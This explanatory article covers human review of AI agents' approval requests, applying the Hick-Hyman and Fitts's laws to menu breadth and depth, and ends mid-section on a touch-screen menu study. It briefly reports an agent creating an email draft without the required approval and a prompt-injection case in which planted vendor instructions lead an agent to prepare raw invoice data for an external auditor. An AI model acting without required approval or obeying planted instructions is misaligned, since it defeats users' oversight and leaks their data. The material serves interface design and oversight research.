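# Hick's law, Fitts's law and human approval of AI actions: what menu breadth and depth do to reviewers' speed and accuracy

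## What does a person do when an AI agent asks for approval?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Because some of these actions are hard to undo, many agents stop before a consequential step and wait for a person, the reviewer, to approve or reject it. The approval interface is everything the reviewer sees and uses to make that decision, including the request, the evidence behind it, any menus and the buttons.

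The designer of an approval interface has to decide how much to show at once and how much to put behind further clicks. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades. The Hick-Hyman law describes how long people take to choose among options, and Fitts's law describes how long they take to point at a target. Together, the laws can be used to estimate how long someone needs to pick an item from a menu. An approval also ends with a pick from a menu, but the reviewer has to be right as well as quick. No published experiment appears to have varied the breadth and depth of an approval menu and counted how many bad actions reviewers approve. Any prediction therefore has to rely on experiments with ordinary menus and on separate studies of reviewers.

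### What agents ask for, and how often

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviews the public documentation of 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen had run-time approval, where the agent pauses mid-task for a person's decision. Sixteen let people limit the agent's reach, for instance to certain folders, and 14 let people write rules for it.

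Those figures count the features on offer, not the requests each person receives, which vary widely in number. Wang and colleagues point out that a single instruction to a coding agent, such as to refactor a login module, can trigger dozens of prompts. By contrast, recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start terminal sessions by default in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Users who want to decide for themselves can switch to Manual mode.

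In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account and had them draft and send email, and they gave the desktop agents a local folder to test permissions for reading and deleting files. Four of the five agents asked the user to make at least some decisions as they arose. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which drives a remote browser and for which the researchers could not set any permissions. Michael and Roesner also read 21 proposed permission systems, nearly all from research papers (not the 21 products that Wang and colleagues surveyed). By contrast, only three of the proposed systems relied on a person to judge actions in real time.

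Coding agents ask for approval of a somewhat different set of actions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, the agent needs approval to edit files outside its workspace or to run commands that use the network. It can also ask before making calls with side effects to connected apps, and it always needs approval for calls that an app marks as destructive. These requests go to the user unless someone has set up a reviewing agent to handle them.

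An AI agent does not always ask for approval when its settings require it, and when it doesn't ask, there is no reviewer's decision to predict. Claude's chatbot lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected, and they reproduced the behaviour at least three times.

### One approval in five parts

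*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much an approval can involve. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. While doing this, the agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Sending the file would break the user's instruction, even though the user has allowed the tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice rows.

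To answer an approval request correctly, the reviewer has to find the evidence, read it, judge the action, choose a response and point at the button.

The evidence here is the step in which the agent put raw rows into the file. A prompt that shows only the pending action leaves that step out, so the reviewer would have to open the file or look through the agent's earlier steps to find it. Finding it also depends partly on knowing there is something to look for. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that people understand agents mainly through what they can observe, such as outputs, file changes and logs, and remain unsure what agents do with data behind the scenes.

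The reviewer then reads what they found, which can be slow even when finding it was easy. A specialist may need a minute to work out a shell command that is in plain view.

To judge an action, the reviewer has to combine what the user allowed, what exactly is about to happen and how earlier steps connect the two. In the invoice case, the "summary totals only" restriction, the file of raw rows and the email the user asked for are each harmless alone, but emailing that file to the auditor would break the restriction. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied also weighed the action's scope and risk, its fit with the task, and how well they knew the agent and the environment it was running in.

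After reaching a verdict, the reviewer may still have to choose how to respond. Someone who has decided that the file must not go out might be able to reject the request, edit it or reject it with an explanation, and these can have different effects. According to Anthropic's documentation, a bare "No" in Claude Code's main conversation stops the agent's turn, while a "No" with a comment gives the agent a reason and lets it continue. Finally, the reviewer moves the mouse to a button or, in a terminal, presses a key or two.

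Real reviewers don't go through the five parts in order. They go back for more evidence after first trying to judge the action, or decide halfway through the reading. They can also skip finding, reading and judging. A reviewer who presses "Yes" immediately has still chosen a response and operated a button, and the agent will proceed as it would after a careful review.

### Breadth and depth in approval interfaces

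Breadth is the number of items shown at one level of a menu or display. Depth is the number of levels a person must pass through to reach an item or a piece of evidence, so anything visible on the opening screen is at depth one. Neither depends on the amount of text, so a 300-character command counts as one item.

In most approval interfaces, breadth and depth can describe either the menu of answers or the body of evidence. The two can have different shapes, so it is a mistake to call an interface "broad" without saying which one is meant.

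Wang and colleagues found that requests to approve a single command or call are the most common kind in production. A Claude Code prompt of this kind shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (npm test) and four answers. The reviewer can approve once, approve and stop being asked about commands of that form, approve and hand later decisions to the second model, or refuse. The answer menu has a breadth of four and a depth of one, or two if the reviewer opens the comment field on "Yes" or "No". The reviewer has two lines of evidence, and no item on the prompt explains what the test suite does.

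Other designs offer fewer or more choices. The confirmation pattern that AWS describes for its Bedrock agents presents a function's name and parameter values for a yes-or-no answer, a menu breadth of two. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, defines four responses (approve, edit, reject, or reply directly), and the developer chooses which ones each tool allows.

An agent can also submit a plan before it starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project, writes a plan and offers three answers: approve and let the second model review the actions, approve but inspect each edit, or keep planning. This answer menu is smaller than the one for a test command, but the evidence is much larger because its breadth is the number of steps in the plan. If every step is fully written out, the depth is one. If a step opens to reveal the commands under it, those commands are at depth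 two. The reviewer of a ten-step plan may have to make ten separate judgements but can give only one answer for the whole plan.

When many actions wait at once, the interface becomes a queue. Expertise AI's help page *Approvals* describes a typical one. A "Pending" list holds every action awaiting review, and the user opens an item to see exactly what the agent plans to do, then edits, approves or rejects it. Breadth is the number of waiting actions, and each action's details are at depth two. A queue's breadth changes with the agent's workload, unlike a fixed menu's, so the item a reviewer wants has no permanent place on the screen. The reviewer may not be the person who set the task. AWS recommends a different, asynchronous arrangement in which reviewing is a separate role.

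The remaining common form is the trace, a record of the agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues gave one group of participants a flat trace, which listed events in time order for workflows of up to twelve steps. All the evidence was at depth one, and breadth grew with the length of the workflow. Reviewers can overlook evidence even when a flat trace puts all of it in view. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that participants missed small but consequential errors in a verbose display of an agent's steps.

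The usual alternative is to collapse the detail. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for watching and steering agents over long tasks. The interface has four major tabs, for the agent's activity, the task definition, the files and the debug messages, and four minor tabs that show the agent's steps at different levels of detail. To find one entry in the detailed log, a reviewer picks a major tab, then a minor tab, and then searches the log, which puts the entry at depth three. Traces of any sub-agents (helpers to which the main agent hands part of its work) open separately from small icons. No screen is crowded, but the reviewer has to guess from a tab's label whether the decisive fact is behind it.

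In the invoice example, the same fact about report.csv could be missing from a prompt, appear on the third line of a flat list, or take two choices to reach in a set of tabs.

### How a decision goes wrong

A reviewer's decision has four possible outcomes:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal ought to go ahead** | Correct approval | Wrongful rejection |
| **Proposal ought to be rejected** | Unsafe approval | Correct rejection |

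The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve. A reviewer could score zero by rejecting everything, so Hossain and colleagues also report how many legitimate proposals reviewers approved. The rest count as wrongful rejections. With the plainest prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, reviewers approved 66 of 120 forbidden proposals and 110 of 120 legitimate ones. The unsafe approval rate was 55% and the wrongful rejection rate was about 8%.

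Both kinds of error can be either slips or misjudgements. In a slip, the reviewer chooses an item or button they didn't intend. For example, they spot the raw invoice rows, mean to refuse, and hit "Yes". In a misjudgement, the reviewer chooses the button they intended but is wrong about the proposed action. For example, they recognise the auditor's name, think no more about it, and hit "Yes" on purpose. The agent's log would contain the same approval in both cases, but the remedies differ. Larger or better separated buttons might prevent the slip but would not prevent the misjudgement.

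Some slips don't appear in the table. A reviewer who means to approve one harmless command may select the neighbouring option, which also stops future questions. The approval is correct, but the reviewer has also granted a standing permission by mistake. The Claude Code documentation records a worse slip. In versions before 2.1.235, if a user pressed Shift+Tab while typing a comment on a file prompt, the program discarded the comment and allowed the action for the rest of the session, even if the comment was explaining a refusal.

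The last term is prevalence, the share of all proposals that ought to be rejected. In the study by Hossain and colleagues it was one half, since each participant saw six malicious proposals and six benign ones. An office worker with a well-behaved agent would presumably see a far smaller share of bad proposals. If *p* is prevalence, *u* the unsafe approval rate and *w* the wrongful rejection rate, then *N* proposals lead on average to *Npu* unsafe approvals and *N*(1 − *p*)*w* wrongful rejections. With the plain prompt's rates, a thousand proposals and a prevalence of 50%, reviewers let 275 bad actions through, and about 84% of their rejections are correct. At 1%, they let through five or six, and only about 5% of their rejections are correct; the rest hold up legitimate work. This calculation assumes that *u* and *w* stay fixed as prevalence falls, but people who almost never see a bad proposal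 may well review differently.

Hossain and colleagues recorded one total time and one answer for each decision, so their data don't separate finding, reading, judging, choosing and pointing. The Hick-Hyman law and Fitts's law come from much simpler tasks, in which a person already knows what each signal calls for or where the target is. Which of the five parts of an approval can these laws predict?

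## What do the Hick-Hyman law and Fitts's law say?

The two laws cover the last two parts of an approval, choosing a response and pointing at the button. The Hick-Hyman law predicts choice time, the time between seeing a signal and starting the matching response. Fitts's law predicts how long the hand then takes to reach its target. Neither law covers finding the evidence, reading it or judging the action, because the original experiments didn't include those tasks.

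### The Hick-Hyman law

In its usual form, the law is

*T* = *a* + *bH*

where *T* is the choice time and *H* is the uncertainty about which signal will come next. Researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* by fitting a line to measured times. The constant *a* covers whatever takes equally long however many signals there are, such as noticing that something has happened. The slope, *b*, is the extra time that each added bit of uncertainty costs.

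A bit is the uncertainty that the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. If eight signals are equally likely, three such questions always identify the right one, so the uncertainty is three bits. In general, *n* equally likely signals give

*H* = log2 *n*

Each doubling of *n* therefore adds one bit, and going from 8 signals to 16 should add no more time than going from 2 to 4.

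When some signals are likelier than others, the formula weights each one by its probability *p*:

*H* = Σ *p* log2(1/*p*)

Four lamps that light equally often give two bits. If one lights half the time, another a quarter of the time and the other two an eighth each, *H* is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3, or 1.75 bits. The law predicts slightly faster responses on average in the uneven case.

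This measure of uncertainty, called entropy, comes from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in the 1940s. Psychologists of the 1950s borrowed it by treating a person as a communication channel, with signals going in and responses coming out at a limited rate. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, went back to the experiments of that period to see what the law covers. (HCI is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.)

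The British psychologist William Hick published his experiments in 1952. He arranged ten lamps in an irregular circle and gave the participant a Morse key for each of their ten fingers. Every five seconds a device lit a lamp at random, and the participant pressed the matching key. Hick was the only participant in his first experiment. He practised for more than 8,000 trials, varied the number of possible lamps from two to ten, and removed the trials on which he pressed the wrong key. His choice times rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps.

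Hick got a better fit with log2(*n* + 1) than with log2 *n*. He explained the extra 1 as the possibility of no signal. A person waiting at the keys doesn't know which lamp will light or whether one is about to, so "nothing yet" counts as one more alternative. With a single lamp, log2 *n* gives zero bits and Hick's version gives one. Both versions remain in use. In *Interactive Inference*, Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues (2025) add the 1, while Liu and colleagues mostly use log2 *n*.

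Suppose a person who has been choosing between two equally likely keys now has to choose among eight. The uncertainty rises from log2 2 = 1 bit to log2 8 = 3 bits. The slope in Hick's task was about 200 milliseconds per bit, so the law predicts an extra 2 × 200 = 400 milliseconds. There is no need to know *a*, which is the same for two keys as for eight. Hick's own version gives a rise of log2 9 − log2 3, about 1.58 bits, and an extra 320 milliseconds or so at the same slope. (Strictly, each version needs its own fitted slope.)

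If uncertainty is what slows people down, then adding signals should be only one way to slow them. The American psychologist Ray Hyman tested this in 1953. His participants called out the name of whichever lamp lit up, and he varied the uncertainty in three ways:

- He changed the number of lamps.
- He made some lamps light more often than others.
- He introduced rules about the order, so that after one particular lamp, for example, another was certain to follow.

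Hyman proposed that choice time increases linearly with uncertainty, *H*, up to three bits. Later experiments found much the same line whether the experimenter changed the number of options, their probabilities or how predictably one followed another. The law therefore uses *H* rather than just the number of options. For example, a person facing eight options who can usually guess the next one should respond more like someone with three or four.

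### Range, compatibility and practice

The straight line holds from 1 bit to 3 or 4 bits, or from 2 to about 8 to 16 equally likely signals. Beyond that, people tend to be faster than the formula predicts. Paul Fitts and Michael Posner observed that choice time seldom exceeds one second, whatever the number of possible signals, whereas the formula predicts that a thousand signals would add about two seconds at 200 milliseconds per bit. The upper limit depends on the task, however. The psychologist Irwin Pollack found that the straight line continued to about 10 bits when participants named words.

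The slope varies even more than the range. One cause is compatibility, meaning how directly a signal indicates its response. If the digit 4 appears on a screen, saying "four" is easier than saying "seven" because an experimenter has paired the two. Hick's lamps and keys had only moderate compatibility, since participants had to learn which key went with which lamp. In an experiment by Leonard, participants rested their fingers on vibrators and pressed whichever one vibrated. In one by Mowbray, they read numerals aloud. Liu and colleagues report that the number of possible signals made virtually no difference to choice time in either task, so the slope was close to zero.

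Long practice can also flatten the slope. Mowbray had a person practise a key-pressing task for six months, after which choosing among as many as ten possibilities took no longer than choosing between two, though the psychologist Alan Welford later questioned this result. Knight and Dagnall reported that the slope fell from 73 to 23 milliseconds per bit after two months of practice. Seibel compared sets of 31 and 1,023 signals (about 5 and 10 bits) and found almost no difference in choice time after more than 75,000 trials. Hick practised for only 8,000 trials, which was enough to learn which key belonged to each lamp, but extra lamps still slowed him down.

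Uncertainty and practice are difficult to study separately. People have to learn unequal probabilities before they can respond to them, and this practice flattens the slope the experimenter wants to measure.

Liu and colleagues therefore propose a fuller version of the law, in which choice time in a simple task grows linearly with entropy between 1 and 4 bits, and the slope gets shallower as compatibility and training increase. With enough learning, uncertainty and compatibility may have almost no effect. A slope of 200 milliseconds per bit thus describes Hick's task with lamps and keys, and there is no reason to expect the same slope for a menu.

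### Does the law apply to people using software?

Liu and colleagues also argue that choice time is nearly constant in most interfaces, mainly because stimuli and responses are compatible. In experiments on software, a participant selects item 4 when item 4 lights up, or types the letter *a* when the task calls for an *a*. Researchers rarely ask anyone to select item 10 in response to item 4. Since users have no arbitrary pairing to learn, Liu and colleagues consider all of them experts at this kind of choice, even if they have never seen the program before.

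To show how small the effect can be, they reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on a tablet and one with a mouse, in which a command lit up and the participant selected it. The choice time ran from when the command lit up to the first movement of the finger or pointer. The table compares the slopes from these experiments with those from the laboratory, and shows how much time each slope would add if the number of equally likely options rose from two to eight.

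| Task | Slope (ms per bit) | Added time, 2 to 8 options (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Hick's lamps and keys | about 200 | about 400 |
| Knight and Dagnall, before practice | 73 | 146 |
| Knight and Dagnall, after two months | 23 | 46 |
| Lit command on a tablet, one set finger | 32 | 64 |
| Lit command on a tablet, one of several fingers | 8 | 16 |
| Lit command, mouse | 4 | 8 |

These results are convincing for commands that light up, but an ordinary menu doesn't highlight the item the user wants. A reviewer who wants to refuse an agent's request has to find the word "No" on the screen. Liu and colleagues write that when the signal is the user's own goal, selecting an item may involve searching the screen or comparing items, and they advise designers to study those processes directly. The total time to pick an item can therefore grow with the length of the menu even if choice time stays constant.

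Other researchers do apply the law to menus, mainly for people who already know them. In 2007 Cockburn, Gutwin and Greenberg proposed a model of menu performance that combines pointing time with visual search time for novices and Hick-Hyman decision time for experts, and includes a gradual change from novice to expert. They found that its predictions matched measured performance on four menu designs extremely well. Similarly, a textbook page, *menu breadth*, recommends Hick's law for menus that are ordered or well known. According to the page, if a menu is new to the user and has no recognisable order, the user scans the items one by one, so the time grows in proportion to their number.

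Liu and colleagues object that a logarithmic curve is weak evidence for the Hick-Hyman law, because other processes produce the same curve. Someone looking for a name in an alphabetical list can jump to the middle, discard half the list and repeat. Their search time will grow with the logarithm of the list's length, but Hick's participants were not searching. Liu and colleagues examined six interface studies that had used the law. Five reported a logarithmic result, but four of the six concerned visual search. They also reject the popular argument that the law supports splitting long menus into shorter ones, since a logarithmic formula favours showing all the items at once.

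The objection about searching is weaker against the model by Cockburn and colleagues, which applies the Hick-Hyman law to people who no longer need to search. But the successful test of that model isn't conclusive evidence for the law either. The model's predictions combine the times for choosing, pointing and, for less practised users, searching, so they could be accurate even if the slope for choosing were somewhat wrong.

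The disagreement is therefore about the slope for a person who knows a menu well and chooses from it according to their own intention. The experiments with lit commands didn't measure this slope, and the match between predicted and observed menu performance doesn't isolate it. It seems reasonable to treat the slopes in the table as a range, in which case going from two to eight familiar options would add between 8 and 400 milliseconds. The increase is probably less than the upper figure, because menu labels are more compatible with intentions than Hick's lamps were with his keys.

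### Fitts's law

Once a person has chosen, they still have to move. Paul Fitts, then at Ohio State University, suspected that the system controlling our movements also has a limited capacity for information. In *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System in Controlling the Amplitude of Movement* (1954), Fitts measured the difficulty of an aimed movement in bits:

*ID* = log2(2*D*/*W*)

*ID* stands for index of difficulty. *D* is the distance to the centre of the target, and *W* is the target's width along the direction of movement. (Fitts wrote *A*, for amplitude, instead of *D*.) Doubling the distance or halving the width adds one bit to the index. Doubling both the distance and the width leaves it unchanged.

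Sixteen right-handed male students tapped back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, scoring as many hits as they could in 15 seconds. The plates were 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 inches wide, and their centres were 2, 4, 8 or 16 inches apart, which made 16 combinations with difficulties from 1 to 7 bits. Extra plates on both sides of each target recorded misses. The students used a one-ounce stylus on the first day and a one-pound stylus on the second.

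With the light stylus, movements took an average of 180 milliseconds in the easiest combination and 731 in the hardest. Four of the combinations had a difficulty of exactly 4 bits, ranging from quarter-inch plates 2 inches apart to two-inch plates 16 inches apart. Their average times all fell between 357 and 392 milliseconds. This supports the claim that movement time depends much more on the ratio of distance to width than on either alone.

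The heavy stylus weighed sixteen times as much as the light one, but the hardest combination took only 50 milliseconds longer with it. Fitts concluded that the main limit on speed is the control a movement requires, not the physical effort. He found a similar pattern when people transferred washers between two pins and when they moved pins between holes. Across all these tasks, performance peaked at about 10 to 12 bits per second and dropped for the easiest or most extreme movements.

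As MacKenzie (2018) points out in *Fitts' Law*, Fitts's 1954 paper doesn't contain the equation that most people now know as Fitts's law, *MT* = *a* + *b* × *ID*, where *MT* is movement time. Fitts divided difficulty by time to get a rate and showed that the rate was fairly constant. The later equation still fits his data well. A straight line accounts for 96.6% of the variation among the 16 average times for the light stylus.

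Many researchers now use a slightly different index of difficulty, which gives

*MT* = *a* + *b* log2(*D*/*W* + 1)

MacKenzie gives several reasons for the change. Fitts based his index on an approximation to one of Shannon's theorems that works only when the distance is large compared with the width, while the new formula follows the theorem itself. The new formula also fits the data better, especially for easy movements, and it can't produce a negative difficulty, which would make little sense. If a pointer starts 2 centimetres from the centre of a target 6 centimetres wide, the 1954 formula gives −0.58 bits and the newer one gives 0.42.

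Buttons have a height as well as a width, so a long, shallow button is easier to hit from the side than from above. MacKenzie (1992), in *Movement Time Prediction in Human-Computer Interfaces*, recommends either measuring the button along the line of approach or using the smaller of its two dimensions. Both methods predicted mouse movements better than always using the horizontal width.

A square button 20 pixels wide, with its centre 400 pixels from the mouse pointer, has a difficulty of log2(400/20 + 1) = log2 21, or about 4.39 bits. For pointing with a mouse, MacKenzie uses *a* = 230 milliseconds and *b* = 166 milliseconds per bit, so the predicted time is 230 + 166 × 4.39, or about 960 milliseconds. A 40-pixel button at the same distance has a difficulty of log2 11, or about 3.46 bits, and a predicted time of about 800 milliseconds. Moving the original button to half the distance reduces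 the predicted time by exactly the same amount.

The comparison between the two buttons is more reliable than the absolute times, because the constants differ greatly between studies. MacKenzie lists six sets of constants for selecting targets with a mouse, which give times from about 0.9 to 3.2 seconds for the 20-pixel button. One reason for the spread is that some experiments include time for actions other than aiming, such as pressing the mouse button, which raises *a*. A team that wants absolute predictions for its approval interface should measure its own users.

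Pointing performance also depends on the device. MacKenzie measured an average rate of 6.85 bits per second on touchscreen phones, compared with 3.7 to 4.9 for the mouse in earlier studies. Fitts's law is of little use for a terminal prompt that the reviewer answers with a single key already under their finger, because there is almost no distance to cover.

Choosing and pointing are separate enough that a designer can estimate the time for each and add them. In *Information Capacity of Discrete Motor Responses*, Fitts and Peterson (1964) had participants make single movements to one of two targets. The distance and width of the targets strongly affected movement time but had relatively little effect on the time people took to start moving. Making a button bigger should therefore shorten the movement without much changing how long the choice takes.

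### What the laws assume about errors

Both laws predict time, and both do so for people who make errors at a more or less steady rate.

Hick removed the wrong responses from the results of his first experiment. In a further experiment, he and one other participant deliberately made errors, and he kept these in the analysis. He calculated how much information the key presses carried about the lamps, which falls as wrong presses become more common. Choice time followed this smaller amount of information. A person who hurries can thus respond faster to the same ten lamps, but less reliably. Liu and colleagues cite a later experiment in which Fitts found that, once errors had reduced the information by about 0.6 bits, going faster lost more information than the saved time could make up for.

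Fitts told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed, and they missed only 1.2% of the time with the light stylus and 1.3% with the heavy one. According to MacKenzie, the theory behind Fitts's law treats a target's width as the spread of a person's aim, with 4% of attempts landing outside the target. When the actual miss rate is different, researchers can replace the real width with an "effective" width. For example, if people miss a 5-centimetre target only 2% of the time, the effective width is 4.45 centimetres, because their aim is tighter than the target requires. The law describes rapid movements, so its predictions get worse when people slow down a great deal to avoid missing. It may therefore not apply to a reviewer who moves very cautiously towards "Delete all".

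Neither formula predicts an error rate, and researchers who use these laws measure it and then correct for it. Vertegaal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no model had yet comprehensively explained how human performance relates to errors of execution in a way that generalises across tasks. They proposed their own model and tested it on people driving behind another car.

The errors in all these experiments were also limited to pressing a key that didn't match the lamp or missing the plate. In an approval interface, the closest equivalent is a slip, such as hitting "Yes" when you mean "No". A misjudgement wouldn't count as an error under either law. A reviewer who wrongly believes that report.csv contains only summary totals and clicks "Yes" to approve the email has still chosen the response that matches their belief and hit the button they aimed at.

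## How do the laws predict selection time in a nested menu?

In a nested menu, people choose and point at each level. To find an entry in a detailed log, for example, a reviewer might pick a major tab, then a minor tab, then a line. The total time is the sum of the times at each level, so the prediction depends on how quickly the time at one level grows with the number of options.

### Adding up the levels

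Suppose that every level of a menu offers the same number of options, *B*, and that the user passes through *D* levels to reach one of *N* items. (*D* stood for distance in Fitts's law, but here it stands for depth.) Then

*N* = *B*^*D*, or equivalently *D* = log *N* / log *B*

For instance, three levels of four options lead to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 items. Few real menus are this regular, but the menus in experiments almost always are, as *menu breadth* points out.

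At each level the user finds or chooses an option, points at it and waits for the next level to appear:

*T* = *D* × (choice time + pointing time + system delay)

Under the Hick-Hyman law, choice time is a constant plus an amount proportional to log2 *B*. Pointing time behaves in roughly the same way, because a longer list puts the average item further away without making it any bigger. The system delay doesn't normally depend on breadth. If *F* is the sum of everything that stays constant at each level and *b* is the combined slope for choosing and pointing, then

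*T* = *D* × (*F* + *b* log2 *B*)

Since *D* × log2 *B* equals log2 *N*, this simplifies to

*T* = *b* log2 *N* + *F* × *D*

The term *b* log2 *N* depends only on how many items the menu contains. Picking one of 64 equally likely items takes six bits, whether the user makes one six-bit choice, two three-bit choices or six one-bit choices. The layout affects only *F* × *D*, which grows with every added level.

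The Hick-Hyman term is wrong for people who don't know the menu and see no order in it, because they have to read the options one by one. If this takes *c* seconds per listed item, then

*T* = *D* × (*F* + *cB*)

This version leaves out the logarithmic part of pointing time, which would add the same amount to every layout. A broader menu now requires more reading at each level but has fewer levels, so the fastest menu may be somewhere between the broadest and the deepest.

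### Sixty-four items in four layouts

The table shows the results of both formulas for 64 items, using illustrative values for the slope (0.3 seconds per bit), the fixed cost (1 second per level) and the search time (0.125 seconds per listed item). The search time assumes someone who reads an item in a quarter of a second and, on average, finds the right one about halfway down the list.

| Layout | Levels | Logarithmic choice (s) | Item-by-item search (s) |
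|---|---|---|---|
| One list of 64 | 1 | 2.8 | 9 |
| 8 by 8 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4 by 4 by 4 | 3 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Six levels of 2 | 6 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

In the 8-by-8 menu, for example, each level takes 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 seconds if choice time is logarithmic and 1 + 0.125 × 8 = 2 seconds if the user has to search.

The single list is the fastest layout if decision time grows logarithmically with the number of options, but the slowest if people search through the list. The other three layouts take almost the same time either way, because reading a few options takes about as long as choosing among them. A designer therefore needs to know how people find items in a long list before deciding whether to split it.

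The 2.8 seconds is also an extrapolation, because choosing from 64 items takes 6 bits and the Hick-Hyman line is usually straight only up to 3 or 4 bits. A user who did choose this way might take even less time.

For item-by-item search, setting the derivative of *T* with respect to *B* to zero gives the best breadth:

*B* × (ln *B* − 1) = *F*/*c*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the constants above, *F*/*c* is 8 and the best breadth is just under 8. If each level took 3 seconds of fixed time instead of 1, the best breadth would be about 14. Slow systems therefore favour broad menus, even for people who read every option.

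Lee and MacGregor published a model of this kind in 1985. Bailly, Lecolinet and Nigay describe it in *Visual Menu Techniques* (2016) as probably the first model of menu performance. If pressing a key takes 1 second and the computer takes half a second to respond, the model predicts that the best breadth is about 4 options per menu for people who take a second to read an option, and about 7 for people who take a quarter of a second. These figures come from *depth vs breadth of hierarchical menu* (2015), a web repost of a chapter from Norman's book *The Psychology of Menu Selection*.

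Paap and Roske-Hofstrand objected that practised users know roughly where to look and read only part of the list, which can raise the best breadth well above 8. MacGregor, Lee and Lam accepted this for familiar command menus with fewer than 100 items, but not for databases of more than 10,000 documents. They argued that users won't learn where everything is in a database that large and may reread the options when several look plausible. For menus in such databases, they recommended about five options per screen.

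At the other extreme, *menu breadth* gives a best breadth of around 60 for web menus that take several seconds to load. For 60 to be the best breadth with a fixed delay of 5 seconds, the user would have to scan the list at about 0.03 seconds per item, roughly four times as fast as in the table. The gap between 5 options and 60 comes largely from differences in reading speed and delay, which a design team can measure for its own menu.

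### Why Hick's law doesn't support showing fewer options

To show why Hick's law doesn't justify sorting options into categories, as designers often assume, Liu and colleagues take a website with 32 cars. They compare three designs, using *a* for the constant in the law and *b* for its slope:

- On one page, the user makes a single five-bit choice, which takes *a* + 5*b*.
- With four categories of eight cars, the user makes a two-bit choice and then a three-bit choice, which takes 2*a* + 5*b*.
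- With four pages of eight cars in no particular order, the user looks through 2.5 pages on average, which takes 2.5*a* + 7.5*b*.

If *a* is 1 second and *b* is 0.3 seconds per bit, the three designs take 2.5, 3.5 and 4.75 seconds.

The proof for categories works for any number of items. Dividing *N* items into *k* equal categories replaces one choice of log2 *N* bits with a choice of log2 *k* bits and another of log2(*N*/*k*) bits. These still add up to log2 *N* bits, but the user spends the fixed time *a* twice. A menu with *m* levels takes (*m* − 1) × *a* longer than a single-level menu.

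For unsorted pages, the user looks through (*k* + 1)/2 pages on average, so the time is

(*k* + 1)/2 × [*a* + *b* log2(*N*/*k*)]

Liu and colleagues show that, counting bits alone, a single page is better once *N* reaches *k*^((*k* + 1)/(*k* − 1)), which is about 10 items for four pages. Splitting a smaller menu can save bits, but it still takes longer overall because the extra pages add fixed time. Spreading eight items over four pages, for example, would save half a bit, or 0.15 seconds at the slope above, but add 1.5 seconds of fixed time.

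The advice to show fewer options at a time therefore doesn't follow from Hick's law. Removing 32 items from a 64-item menu saves one bit, but moving them to a submenu only adds a level, because the user may still need them.

Splitting a menu can still be worthwhile if people don't choose the way the law describes. Liu and colleagues offer a more general rule based on the shape of *f*(*n*), the time someone takes to pick from *n* items. The curve is convex if it gets steeper as items are added, and concave if it gets flatter, as a logarithm does.

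If the items have no categories, the designer compares one list of *x* + *y* items with separate lists of *x* and *y*. If picking from an empty list takes no time, a single list is better when *f* is concave, because *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) is at least as large as *f*(*x* + *y*), and splitting is better when *f* is convex. For example, *f* is convex if the user compares every item with every other. A list of 64 has 2,016 possible pairs, but two lists of 32 have only 992 between them. But this saving comes from never comparing items on different lists, so it doesn't help a user who needs the best item overall.

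If the items do have categories, the designer compares the selection time for the whole list, *f*(*xy*), with the time for *x* categories of *y* items, *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). The two are equal if *f* is a pure logarithm. Liu and colleagues reason that real interfaces are more time-consuming than Hick's task, so selection time should grow faster than a logarithm. They conclude that designers should always split items that have categories.

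The rule does not always hold because it ignores the fixed time that each extra level adds. The mathematics behind it assumes that choosing from a single option takes no time, but opening a submenu takes some time however short the submenu is. With the constants from the table, an extra level adds 1 second. Splitting 64 items into eight groups of eight saves 6 seconds of searching, so selection is faster. Splitting 16 items into four groups of four saves 1 second, so there is no gain. Splitting eight items into two groups of four saves only a quarter of a second, so selection is slower.

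Designers can also get much of the benefit of categories without adding a level. Suppose that all 64 items are on one screen in eight labelled groups of eight. At 0.125 seconds per entry, the user takes 1 second to read the labels and 1 second to read the items in one group. Adding the fixed time of 1 second for one screen gives a total of 3 seconds, compared with 4 for the two-level menu and 9 for the unlabelled list. Paap and Roske-Hofstrand found that grouping greatly raised the best breadth in their version of the search model, and *menu breadth* recommends grouping as a practical way to flatten a hierarchy. Grouping requires labels that make the right group obvious and a screen large enough for all the items.

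### Landauer and Nachbar's experiment

*Selection from Alphabetic and Numeric Menu Trees Using a Touch Screen* (Landauer and Nachbar, 1985) tested how breadth affects selection time when the number of items stays the same. Eight people searched for one of 4,096 numbers or words in menus with 2, 4, 8 or 16 options per screen, which had 12, 6, 4 and 3 levels respectively.

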